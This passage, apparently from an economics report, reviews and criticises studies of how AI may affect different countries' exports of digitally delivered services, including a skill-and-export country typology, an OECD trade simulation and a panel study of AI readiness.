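Bjurman Bergman and Wang sort countries by how much they already export and how skilled their digital workforce is. They measure exports of digitally delivered services as a share of the economy in 2023, and skill by GitHub activity per 1,000 people aged 18 to 35. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code.

| | Lower exports | Higher exports |
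|---|---|---|
| **More programming activity** | High-skilled, high-potential economies, such as Viet Nam | Digital export leaders, such as Singapore |
| **Less programming activity** | Emerging builders, such as Uzbekistan | Mature lower-skilled exporters, such as the Philippines |

In their view, mature lower-skilled exporters have the most to lose because they sell a lot of work that requires less advanced skills. Emerging builders have little to lose and could set up firms that use AI from the start. High-skilled economies with few exports could use AI to export more.

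The distinction between existing exporters and newcomers is useful, but the measure of skill is questionable. Programming is one of the services that AI has changed most, so a country with many programmers is not necessarily safe. Bjurman Bergman and Wang acknowledge this and use programming as a sign that people can learn difficult things. The measure also misses other skills, such as those of a Filipino nurse who handles American medical claims but never uses GitHub.

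The dividing lines are the medians of the countries in the chart, so a country could change groups if the researchers added or removed others. The Philippines also does better on another of their measures. In March 2024, its internet users visited ChatGPT almost four times as often as the world average. Frequent use doesn't show that people use it to earn more, but it makes the claim that the country will miss out on AI less convincing.

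### A simulation of trade

*AI meets trade*, by economists at the OECD and Harvard, puts numbers on AI's effect on national income over the next decade. It first estimates how much more productive each industry will become:

gain in productivity = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × increase in the share of firms using AI

The productivity gain per task is 30 percent, based on experiments in customer service, coding and similar work. If AI can help with half of an industry's tasks and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, productivity grows by 6 percent over ten years (0.30 × 0.5 × 0.4).

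The economists then feed these gains into a model of world trade. Industries that become more productive cut their prices, which helps a country when it buys their services and hurts it when it sells competing ones. India could gain or lose a lot, because almost 30 percent of its exports come from the five industries most exposed to AI, which include IT and finance.

In the simulation, AI adds 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year to growth in income per person in India and China, depending on the scenario. Over ten years, that would leave incomes about 4 to 10 percent higher. The gains are much smaller in Indonesia and South Africa, at 0.05 to 0.25 points, and in Mexico and Colombia, at 0.03 to 0.2 points. India's gains are larger partly because the economists assumed a high rate of adoption for India and China.

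The simulation is a poor forecast of service exports because it leaves out the two forces that matter most for them: AI reducing language costs, and multinationals using AI to bring customer service home. The economists acknowledge this, and consider the evidence on language too thin to include. They also assume that the share of people in work stays the same, so a call center agent who loses her job always finds another. The detailed results cover only OECD and G20 countries, which excludes the Philippines and Kenya, and the trade data date from 2019.

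Gambacorta and colleagues, at the Bank for International Settlements, likewise expect emerging economies to gain less than rich ones, because emerging economies have fewer of the industries in which AI is most useful and are less prepared to use it. In a simulation they cite, AI raises output in rich countries by over 2 percentage points more than in emerging economies. Halving every country's preparedness gap with the United States reduces that difference to less than 1 point.

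### AI readiness and exports

*AI Readiness and Exports of Digitally Deliverable Services* (Habib and Kadir, 2026) finds that countries tend to export more digital services as they become better prepared for AI. It combines UNCTAD's export data for 151 countries from 2010 to 2022 with an index of AI readiness that runs from 0 to 100. It compares changes within each country over time and controls for anything that affected all countries in the same year. A one-point rise in readiness goes with a rise of about 3.3 percent in exports, and the link is stronger in developing economies.

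The study provides almost no evidence about generative AI, because ChatGPT was released in the last weeks of the period it covers. It also provides little evidence about older kinds of AI, because its index measures infrastructure, education, innovation, data and government, all of which help a country export services whether or not anyone uses AI. A call center, for example, needs a fast connection and educated staff even if it uses no AI.

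Cause and effect may also run the other way. When Indian or Philippine service exports grow, the industry lobbies for better networks, trains its workers and pays taxes that can fund universities, which raises the country's AI readiness score. Habib and Kadir checked for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect exports only through readiness. Such a factor is hard to find, since almost anything that improves a country's readiness for AI also makes it a better place to run an ordinary software firm.

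Taken literally, the estimate means that a country could raise its digital exports by 38 percent by gaining ten points on the index. Better broadband and schools might well increase exports, but governments already had good reason to expect that in 2010.
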